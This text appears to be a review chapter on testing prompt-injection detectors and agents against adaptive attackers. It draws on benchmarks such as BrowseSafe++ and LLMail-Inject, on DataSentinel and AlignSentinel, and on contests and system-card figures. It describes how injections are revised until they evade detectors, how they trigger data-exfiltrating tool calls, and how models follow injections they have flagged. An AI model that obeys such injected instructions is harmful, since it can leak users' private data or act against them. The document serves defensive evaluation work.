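BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 is five points higher on HTML than on Markdown, even though the injected text is the same. GPT-6 Astra does about equally well on both. Inserting an injection may leave a trace in the HTML that conversion to Markdown removes, and a detector trained on these pages could learn to rely on that trace. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

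BrowseSafe-Guard's second detector reached an F1 of 93.3% with a false positive rate (FPR) of 6.1% on screenshots. The best of four prompted models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an F1 of 78.7% and an FPR of 28.1%, but the comparison included none of the strongest models.

### How the training and test pages were separated

Both pages of a pair are always on the same side of the split, which avoids the leakage that Yen found. The only other detail Chen and colleagues give about the split is the number of pairs on each side. All 24 attack types and all 12 kinds of website appear in both sets, and each kind of website has between 21% and 26% of its pairs in the test set. A random split would produce roughly the same distribution. The paper reports no test on an attack type, website or period withheld from training.

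Exact duplicates are unlikely to be a large problem, because the 32,187 pairs from live websites contain at least 30,552 distinct injections. Close variants could still appear on both sides of the train/test split. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed on the public web.

Results from the earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe, suggest how detectors might score on a stricter split. Zhang and colleagues trained a larger detector on BrowseSafe. Its F1 was 0.905 on the standard split, 0.935 on withheld websites, 0.863 on withheld attack types and 0.788 when the injections were in parts of the page that had contained none during training.

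Every injection in BrowseSafe++ has a date, so it could also be used to test detectors on attacks from after a cutoff date. Chen and colleagues recommend this test but have not published one. They counted 133 combinations of attack type, placement and goal that first appeared in 2026.

### Attacks revised after each failure

The injections in BrowseSafe++ are fixed, so Chen and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, BrowseSafe-Adapt, on seven agents and 1,024 tasks. The first attempt used the original injection. After each failure, language models revised it based on the agent's behavior, for up to 64 attempts in total. A predefined check determined whether the attack achieved its goal.

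These attacks target agents with no separate detector. The last two columns split the final success rates by whether the attacker wanted only to change the answer or to change something in the simulated workspace, such as by sending a message.

| Agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Answer goals | Workspace goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
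| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Success rates rose from 0.49–4.00% to 30.66–95.41%. Some of the increase could come from trying more often, since one success in 64 attempts is enough, and the paper doesn't report the success rate when the original injection is repeated 64 times. But repetition can't be the main cause for Kimi K2. At its original success rate of 0.59%, 64 tries would succeed on at most about 32% of tasks, far below the 95.4% observed.

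### An agent behind BrowseSafe-Guard

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard screening each Markdown page. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked, then continued its task.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success of original injections | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
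| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Clean tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but the attacks still succeeded on 84.2% of tasks within 64 attempts. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the detector had let the page through. It raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0 and offered more protection against an attacker with only a few tries. When no attack was present, it reduced the share of tasks completed by nearly seven percentage points.

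### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

A model that can recognize an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the attacked pages in two tests. In one, the model decided whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it acted as an agent carrying out the user's task. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page in the detection test.

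The 74% figure is not the share of detected injections that models follow. GPT-6 Astra, for example, flagged and followed the injection on only 1.6% of pages, compared with 15.8% for Opus 5.5 and 19.7% for Sonnet 5.

The 74% detection rate among followed injections is close to the models' overall rate. Judging by their published scores, they flagged about 78% of all attacked Markdown pages on average. If recognizing an injection strongly protected a model from following it, the rate among followed injections should be much lower than the overall rate. But the 74% pools models that differ greatly in how often they detect and follow injections, so comparing the two rates within each model would give better evidence.

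The judge also counted any movement toward the injected instruction as following it, including partial compliance or an unrequested change of tone. In the adaptive test, where an attack succeeded only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2.1% of tasks. The agents were also instructed to carry out every step without pausing for confirmation, which may have made them more compliant. A flag doesn't prove that the model noticed the injection, since Sonnet 5 also flagged 21% of the clean Markdown pages.

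Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a similar gap with older models and a wider range of risks. The models recognized a risky action more than 98% of the time from a short description and 60% to 88% of the time from a full record of an agent's run. When they continued the run themselves, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. Those rates are probably low partly because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already done something risky.

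Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behavior rose from 18% to 80% when a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action. The 74% in BrowseSafe++ likewise suggests that many models could stop most of the injections they would otherwise follow by first screening the page in a separate call, although they would also block many clean pages.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found some evidence of this separation inside small and mid-sized open models that had to stay in the role of a customer-service agent. Qwen3-4B represented the attack well before the layers that determined its response. A probe could tell from early layers whether an attack was present, but interventions before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied.

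Most detectors estimate only whether an input is suspicious. *BASIS* (2026) instead uses a model's attention weights to predict whether that model would follow the injection, so it can avoid refusing inputs whose injections would fail anyway.

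## Detectors tested by attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker keeps changing an injection until one version gets past the detector under test, whereas the attacks in a withheld dataset were not written to evade that detector. BrowseSafe-Adapt measured how much adapting helps attackers against agents. DataSentinel is the clearest example for detectors. Its developers trained it against a simulated adaptive attacker and reported that it missed few attacks, but about three months later another group cut the detection rate of detectors with the same basic design to as low as 0%.

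### Sampling attacks and searching for errors

A test on a withheld dataset estimates a detector's average FNR on existing attacks, which can be much lower than the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the possible wordings of some injection. A test on 1,000 random wordings will find about ten misses, correctly giving an FNR of about 1%. But an attacker who can try 200 wordings and see which ones work has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts.

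An adaptive test can't replace a withheld dataset, because an adaptive attacker changes only the attacks, and the false positive rate stays the same. A detector that flagged every input would pass any adaptive test. A new dataset can reveal new false positives because it often includes unfamiliar harmless text, as the Enron emails did for Fomin's probe.

One successful attack proves that an attacker can evade the detector, but a failed search is weaker evidence because it may have been too short or too poorly designed to find an attack that works. Formal worst-case guarantees would resolve this uncertainty, but Shi and colleagues noted in 2025 that these existed only for small models in toy settings. Results from adaptive attacks therefore give a lower limit on what attackers can achieve.

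### Knowledge, attempts and success

A detector's test results depend on how much the attacker knows. Some testers let the attacker see only what the agent does, while others provide the detector itself, including all its parameters. Giving the attacker this much access is sensible because a detector that depends on secrecy may fail once its details leak. If attackers search equally hard, withstanding a better-informed one is stronger evidence that the detector is robust.

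The number of attempts matters at least as much. VentureBeat, a technology news site, took figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report of test results that the developer published with the model. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight. Some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, so nobody can calculate the rate for 200 attempts from the rate for one.

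A success rate can also be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is a share of scenarios, the attacker succeeded in about one in 244. If it is a share of attempts, the attacker averaged 0.82 successes per scenario and could have succeeded in anywhere from 0.41% to 82% of scenarios, depending on how the successes were spread.

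An attack succeeds only if it both evades the detector and achieves the attacker's goal. An injection may evade the detector because it no longer asks for anything useful to the attacker, while a persuasive one may be blocked. Evaluators therefore have to report the share of attacks that do both, because it can't be calculated from the two separate rates. If half of the attacks evade detection and half achieve their goal, the share that does both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

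Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, came close to doing so for AttentionTracker, the detector that averages attention weights over a few heads. The table gives AttentionTracker's false negative rate (FNR) on OpenPromptInjection and on MMLU-PI, a benchmark they built from exam questions.

| What the attacker could change | FNR, OpenPromptInjection | FNR, MMLU-PI |
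|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed attack) | 0% | 69% |
| The text leading into the injected request | 66% | 100% |
| That text and the injected instruction | 96% | 100% |

They found that every adapted attack that evaded the detector also made the model give the attacker's answer, so the false negative rates under adaptive attack are also the rates of full success. The adaptive tests used only 50 and 25 cases, but a rise from 0% to 66% is far too large to be due to chance. Before adaptation, AttentionTracker had an AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks.

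The same study shows why a tester should vary the attacker's goals. The paper introducing StruQ, one of the fine-tuning defenses, had reported a success score of 0.04 for an automated search, measured mostly with a single injected request. With many different requests, Jia, Shao and colleagues measured 0.80 on one benchmark and 0.88 on the other before adapting the search to StruQ. After they adapted it, the score was 1.00 on both.

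Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. Against SecAlign, a hand-designed attack scored 0.06 in its standard form and 0.04 when adapted, while an automated search rose from 0.24 to 0.46. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the figure to report is the highest score across all the attacks tried, including the standard ones.

### DataSentinel and known-answer detection

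DataSentinel instructs a separate language model, the detection model, to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being checked. If that text is an ordinary restaurant review, the model outputs the key and the review passes. If the review contains an injection, the detection model may follow it, as the application's own model would, and fail to output the key. The detector flags any text that leads the model to omit the key.

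This is known-answer detection, an idea that Yohei Nakajima posted in 2022. The detection model must be easy to distract, because a model that resisted every injection would repeat the key whatever the text contained. It must also reliably repeat the key when the text is harmless. Off-the-shelf models did not do both well, and according to Jia, Shao and colleagues, earlier studies had already found that the original method did not work well enough against existing attacks.

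Yupei Liu, Yuqi Jia and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the detection model, as they describe in *DataSentinel* (2025). They set up the training as a game with two alternating stages:

1. A simulated attacker revises injections so that they escape the current detection model and still work as attacks.
2. The researchers update the detection model so that it loses the key on the revised injections but still repeats it after clean text.

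The detection model then faces new attacks made for its updated version. This is a more serious attempt to prepare for adaptive attackers than training on a fixed list of attacks. The evaluation was also stricter than most because it included an optimized adaptive attack by an attacker who knew everything about the detector except the key.

DataSentinel's FNR under this attack was at most 6%, except when the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). There it missed 87% of the attacks, probably because the attacker hardly needs an instruction. Someone who wants a bad review rated as positive can add text that simply sounds positive, which contains no instruction to distract the detection model. The application then gives the attacker's answer, although the added text is arguably misleading data rather than an injection.

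An average over all task pairs would have hidden this. OpenPromptInjection's seven tasks can be paired in 49 ways, and if one pair were at 87% and the other 48 at 6%, the average would be less than 8%.

The low false negative rates elsewhere have a limitation similar to that of a random split, because the training and test attackers were both automated optimizations with similar aims. The test therefore mainly measured whether the detection model had learned to handle that kind of search. Testing against an attacker with a different approach would be closer to testing on a held-out attack family.

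All five of DataSentinel's developers also co-wrote *A Critical Evaluation*, which appeared a month later and recommends that researchers try their best to adapt attacks to their own defenses. Its case studies cover five defenses but not DataSentinel.

The independent result came in July 2025, when *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues) reported an adaptive attack that reduced the detection rate of known-answer defenses to as low as 0%. The paper attributed the failure to the structure of the design. If this is right, more rounds of the training game would not have helped much, because training changes the detection model but not the design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about most of the published defenses it examined.

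DataSentinel also had high error rates on the fixed attacks in AlignSentinel's benchmark. Those figures are less independent than the July result because Yuqi Jia and Neil Gong helped develop both systems and were comparing AlignSentinel with their earlier work.

### AlignSentinel after 50 steps

To test AlignSentinel against an adaptive attacker, Jia and colleagues took attacks from OpenPromptInjection and used an automated search to revise each one for 50 steps. The search had access to the probability that the detector assigned to the misaligned class. The revisions were meant to both evade detection and make the model give the attacker's answer.

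| Underlying model | FNR, before → after | ASR without the detector, before → after | Most that could both evade and succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 5% | 48% → 20% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 8% | 41% → 17% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% → 5% | 49% → 19% | 5% |

The last column is derived from the others, because the paper reports how often attacks evaded the detector and how often they worked, but not how often they did both. The share that did both after the search is at most the FNR, and could be zero if none of the attacks that evaded the detector still worked.

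Jia and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off in which attacks that evade the detector lose much of their power over the model, but the attack success rate (ASR) does not establish this. It is an average over all the revised attacks, at least 92% of which did not evade the detector. Showing a trade-off would require the ASR among the few that did. A trade-off is still plausible for a detector that uses the model's own attention weights, because an injection may have to draw attention away from the task to work.

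The fall in ASR could also mean that the search was poor. The attacker wanted to keep the ASR high while evading the detector, but after 50 steps the ASR had dropped by more than half and the detector still caught at least 92% of the attacks. Since the search made ASR much worse and evasion only slightly better, it probably did not find the best attacks available. The search against AttentionTracker followed the same general framework and, on the same benchmark, produced attacks that both evaded the detector and worked in at least 66% of cases. That comparison favors AlignSentinel, although the AttentionTracker test used a much smaller underlying model and the two searches may have differed in length.

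The test suggests that AlignSentinel does not collapse under a short search by an informed attacker, but it does not show what would happen after 500 steps, with several starting points per attack, or with a different balance between the two aims. Reporting the FNR at several points during the search would have helped, because a rate that levels off after 20 steps is more reassuring than one still rising at step 50.

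The test also seems to have covered only the Avg-first version of the detector. The starting error rates are identical to those of Avg-first on this benchmark and differ from those of Enc-first, the version that generalized better in the fixed tests. On Llama, making the detector less strict to reduce its 15% FPR would raise its FNR under attack.

### How Google DeepMind tested defenses for Gemini

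In May 2025, Shi and colleagues described how Google DeepMind had been attacking its own Gemini models. In these tests, the attacker can place text in an email or document that the model will fetch but can't control what the user types. The attacker's goal is to make the model send them private information through a tool call. An attack counts as successful only if the call contains the private information in the correct format, a stricter standard than whether the model seems influenced.

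The attacker may know roughly what the user will ask, but not the private information or the earlier conversation. At the lower level of access, the attacker sees only the model's final output. At the higher level, the attacker also sees information such as output probabilities, which outsiders can sometimes approximate.

Because the attacker can't see the real conversation, the researchers develop each attack on a training set of invented conversations and measure its success on a separate test set. They concentrate on attacks that work across many users and contexts, since an attacker can prepare one with few resources and send it to many people.

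The team tested defenses first against fixed attacks and then against attacks adapted to each defense. The defenses in the fixed tests included a classifier for retrieved data, a filter for improbable text, paraphrasing and a step in which the model reviews its own behavior. Many defenses that performed well against the fixed attacks failed after small changes to those attacks, so a company relying on the fixed results alone could easily have chosen one of them.

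Google DeepMind then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks and tested it again with adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues report that this training made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but they consider it insufficient by itself because nobody can list every possible attack. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. A low ASR may therefore mean just that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's request, and a more capable successor may lose this protection.

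These tests covered the model and selected defenses, without the further safeguards in Google's products. The Gemini versions tested are now old, but the team designed the attacks to run continuously against each new version, so it does not have to rely on results from earlier ones.

### Recent system cards

Developers' figures from 2026 mostly measure how well a model resists injections by itself. They are useful for judging detectors only where the developer tested the same model with and without extra protection. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had a success rate of 57.1% by the 200th attempt with safeguards and 78.6% without them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. How easily an attacker gets through therefore depends a good deal on what the agent is doing.

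Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better in a browser. The news site The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 3.7% for the model alone and zero in products with Auto Mode, which has one layer that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. Because the two layers were tested together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scanner. If the attackers adapted only to the model without Auto Mode, the result also doesn't show how well the scanner handles attacks adapted to it.

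Evaluations are hard to compare. For Claude Sonnet 5, The Decoder reports a 0.93% attack success rate in the same browser tests without the extra layers, whereas BrowseSafe-Adapt succeeded on 30.7% of its tasks within 64 attempts. Much of that difference may come from BrowseSafe-Adapt's attacks with answer goals, which succeeded far more often than those with workspace goals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports. It also states that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in one respect. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this as text that users paste in themselves. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October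 that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had improved too.

Detectors can also miss instructions in pasted text. A filter between the tools and the model never receives the pasted text. A detector trained on Jacob and colleagues' labels, which treat typed chatbot messages as harmless, would learn to let it through. AlignSentinel compares a user's message with the system prompt but doesn't compare parts of the message with each other. If a user pastes in a stranger's email and asks for a summary, an instruction in the email may conflict with that request but not with the system prompt.

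### The case for a detector that attackers can evade

One argument for detectors is that most attackers don't adapt. A few dozen templates account for nearly all the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, and a detector that recognizes those templates would stop many attacks with little effort. BrowseSafe-Guard also blocked most of the pages whose injections the attacker had not yet revised.

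Testers also give their attackers advantages that many real ones lack. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it or whether a detector flagged it, and would struggle to get 64 informative attempts at the same task. Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice. Shi and colleagues describe the usual aim of security measures as making an attack more difficult and expensive, even if it remains possible in theory.

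This is a good argument for running a detector, but it is weaker for the attacks that Google DeepMind worries about most, those that work on many users. One skilled attacker can spend weeks finding such an attack, perhaps on a private copy of a public detector, and then sell or publish it. People with no particular skill can then use it, and the detector will suddenly miss many more attacks, even if it caught crude ones reliably in the past.

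The two positions are compatible if the operator doesn't rely on the detector alone. Shi and colleagues recommend defenses at every layer of the system. For example, an email assistant that must ask before sending files outside the company still has some protection if its detector misses an injection.

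## LLMail-Inject: attacks from a public contest

In LLMail-Inject, a public contest led by Microsoft, 839 people wrote emails to attack a simulated email assistant, saw how far each attack got, and revised it. Their 208,095 unique submissions are now a common source of attacks for training and testing detectors.

According to Microsoft's *Announcing the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024), entrants had to write an email that got past the defenses and made the assistant's language model perform a specific tool call. In some scenarios, the assistant's search also had to retrieve the email. The organizers varied the language model, the search settings and the defenses, which included detectors. The prize pool was $10,000.

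A second phase began in March 2025. It reused two scenarios with stronger defenses, including a blocklist based on earlier submissions, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025).

### How far each submission got

The contest recorded separately whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email got past the defense, whether the model called the tool, and whether the call had the right destination and content. Full success required all of these. Hashmi and colleagues counted the outcomes for all 461,640 recorded submissions, including repeats of the same text.

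| Outcome | Phase 1 (370,724 submissions) | Phase 2 (90,916 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| Email got past the defense | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Model called the tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The last row comes to about 3,000 working attacks in phase 1 and 300 in phase 2. A rule that predicted that every email would fail would be 99.2% accurate in phase 1 and 99.7% in phase 2 without identifying any working attacks.

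The same figures show how evasion was related to success, which an adaptive test must report. Over both phases, about 50% of submissions got past the defense and about 10% triggered the tool call. If these outcomes were unrelated, about 5% of submissions would have done both. Only 1.7% did, according to Hashmi and colleagues' breakdown, so the defenses caught roughly five in six of the emails that triggered the tool call.

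This fits the trade-off that Jia and colleagues proposed for AlignSentinel, in which text that influences the model is also easier to detect. But differences between scenarios could also produce this pattern, for example if the weakest defenses happened to protect the models that were hardest to manipulate.

### From the first phase to the second

Hashmi and colleagues trained simple text classifiers to predict these outcomes from the email. They first tested the classifiers on a random split, then trained on phase 1 and tested on phase 2.

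| Predicted outcome | F1, random split | F1, phase 1 to phase 2 | F1, phase 2 with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past the defense | 0.821 | 0.457 | 0.654 |
| Triggers the tool call | 0.527 | 0.077 | 0.137 |
| Full success | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.024 |

Even the 0.654 is no achievement, because a rule that predicted every email would get past the defense would score 0.653.

Hashmi and colleagues conclude that random splits overestimate robustness. That is probably right, but part of the drop has other causes. Tool calls and full successes were rarer in phase 2, which by itself lowers F1. The defenses had also changed, so the same email could succeed in one phase and fail in the other. For example, a blocklist built from earlier submissions would stop some emails that had worked before. Among retrieved emails, the phase 1 classifier was slightly worse than guessing at predicting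 which would get past the phase 2 defenses (AUC 0.455).

They also conclude that the later stages are easier to predict. In phase 2, F1 is 0.939 for predicting whether a tool call has the correct destination, compared with 0.053 for predicting whether an email that got past the defense triggers the call. But AUC is lower for the destination (0.625) than for the call (0.704). F1 for the destination is probably high because correct destinations are common. About 84% of submissions that got past the defense and triggered the tool had the right one, so always predicting "correct" would give an F1 of 0.91. Their advice to check a tool call's arguments before executing it is still sensible, because an email program can compare the recipient with the user's request without predicting anything.

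### Submissions as training and test data

*CourtGuard*, a 2025 paper on a detector built from several language-model agents, treats the contest data as more than 460,000 attacks and samples 5,000 of them for testing. At the overall success rate of 0.72%, about 36 of these would have worked in the contest. Labeling the rest as attacks is reasonable, since a failed injection is still an injection. But recall on such a sample barely measures how well a detector catches the emails that worked. A detector that caught every failed submission and missed every full success would have a recall of 99.3%.

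The data also contains few harmless emails, with Hashmi and colleagues finding only 203 in the test set to compare with the submissions. A detector trained or tested on this data therefore needs harmless text from elsewhere, and it may again score well by telling the sources apart rather than by recognizing attacks.

The contest's rules create another shortcut. Entrants were all trying to produce the same kind of tool call, so their emails share details that an attack on a real company wouldn't have. Hashmi and colleagues replaced three such strings, including the target address, in 500 attacks. Recall fell from 82.4% to 55.4% for a detector that used only text features and rules. It fell only from 92.8% to 91.6% for their full framework, which also predicts the attack's stages and checks whether an email asks for an action the user did not request.

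The framework depends heavily on hard negatives. When NotInject prompts were left out of training, its mean F1 over five benchmarks at a strict threshold fell from 0.451 to 0.038, and the number of unseen NotInject prompts it flagged rose from zero to six of 113. The strict threshold is set to limit false alarms on NotInject, so a detector that gives those prompts high scores probably needs a threshold too high to catch most attacks.

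The framework's F1 averaged 0.406 over three divisions of the NotInject data, compared with 0.216 for ProtectAI v2, the best of five published detectors. However, the framework caught only 2.3% of the attacks in an NVIDIA benchmark of tool-using agents. A general-purpose language model used as a judge caught 75% of them, with a similar false positive rate on NotInject.

### Retraining Prompt Guard 2

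Tomer Wetzler, who like Fomin works at Zenity, retrained Prompt Guard 2 on the contest data. His *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers* (Zenity Labs, January 2026) reports that the classifier detected only about 30% of the attacks before retraining. Fomin's probe detected 71.4% when trained without LLMail-Inject.

Wetzler ran the classifier on a dataset of attacks and separated those it caught from those it missed. He then trained it to make its activations for the missed attacks more like its activations for the caught ones. The retrained classifier detected 99.2% of attacks from the same distribution and caught 1,826 of 1,841 that the original had missed. Since 1,826 is 99.2% of 1,841, the reported detection rate may cover only attacks that the original had missed. Wetzler also counts all 208,095 unique submissions as "real attacks", so the result does not show how well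 the classifier detects the few that fully succeeded.

On other datasets, Wetzler's retrained classifier had the highest AUC of the detectors he compared, but it gave harmless inputs extremely high scores. Keeping false alarms low therefore required a very high threshold, and at an FPR of 0.1%, ProtectAI's detector did better. Wetzler recommends the retrained classifier for triage, where people review what it flags, and warns against using it for automatic blocking.

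He attributes the problem to calibration, but poor calibration can't explain a result at a fixed FPR, just as it couldn't explain DeBERTa's recall on Qualifire. The retrained classifier must have scored some harmless inputs higher than many attacks, possibly because the procedure he describes uses only attacks.

### Why retraining needs another round of attack

Attacks that got past a detector are useful training data but a weak test of the retrained version. The original detector scores 0% on them by definition, so almost any change will look like an improvement.

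If a detector misses 100 kinds of attack, a contest finds 40 of them, and retraining fixes all 40, the score on the collected attacks rises from 0% to 100% while 60 kinds still get through. Retraining may also make the detector miss attacks it used to catch. Holding back some of the collected attacks for testing helps only a little, because they come from the same people searching for weaknesses in the same version of the detector, before it was retrained. Entrants to LLMail-Inject averaged about 250 unique submissions each, many of them presumably revisions of one another, so a random split would put close variants in both the training and test sets.

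*CommandSans* (2025) reports that expert attackers found two strategies that worked against an email agent protected by CommandSans, which sanitizes text before the agent acts on it. The developers then retrained CommandSans against one of the strategies and report that it now stops every variant of that strategy that had succeeded before. Those variants were written to beat the previous version, so they don't show how hard it would be to find a new variant that beats the retrained version.

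Microsoft's second phase was closer to the right test because entrants could attack the defenses after the blocklist was in place. About 300 attacks still fully succeeded. The success rate was less than half that of phase 1, but the mix of scenarios and the other defenses had also changed, so the blocklist's contribution is unknown.

### A competition against 13 models

A later contest tested the models behind such defenses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government AI institutes and several AI developers. Participants attacked 13 models working as agents in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tools such as email, 15 coding and 8 operating a graphical interface. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and keep the agent's final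 answer from revealing it.

| | LLMail-Inject | Gray Swan competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 839 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | 271,588 |
| Full successes | about 3,300 (0.7%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Separate detectors | In some defenses | Switched off where possible |
| Prize pool | $10,000 (first phase) | $40,000 |

The success rates aren't directly comparable because Gray Swan's entrants could read the conversation before the injection, knew the exact action to aim for, and had no detector to evade. Gray Swan's competition therefore measures how well models resist injections without a detector. Its attacks could be used to test detectors, but nobody selected them for evading one.

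Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate of any model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Entrants still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that entrants were running out of working attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A defense tested only on attacks that work on weak models may therefore look stronger than it is.

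The attacks were also less varied than you might expect from their number. One person wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. To test a classifier on new attacks from a contest like this, a developer should put all of each entrant's attacks in either the training set or the test set.

### What human entrants add

In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that human attackers consistently outperformed automated methods in evaluations of leading models, and that entrants in the study's own contest defeated all 40 challenges.

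By July 2026, automated search had outperformed human attackers on at least one test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models while those models train to resist it. The researchers tested it on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red could try its attacks on the target and revise them, and it succeeded far more often than the human entrants. GPT-5.5, which was not trained to attack, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target.

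Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The competition results offer some support for this. One type of attack that Wallace and colleagues describe as new when GPT-Red discovered it also had the highest success rate among the human entrants' strategies.

Human attackers also provide a check independent of the developer's own attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red to test it on the competition's scenarios. These new attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, but another attacker might do better, as one did against DataSentinel. GPT-5.6 resisted all the old human attacks, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. Replaying only those attacks would have missed the weaknesses that GPT-Red found.

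Replays can also exaggerate improvement because agents don't always respond in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A developer who replays old attacks on an updated agent should therefore replay them on the old one too, to see how many fail even without the update.

According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition through August 2026 to keep the attacks current, and has since organized a three-week bug bounty for indirect injections against agents running in their production software.
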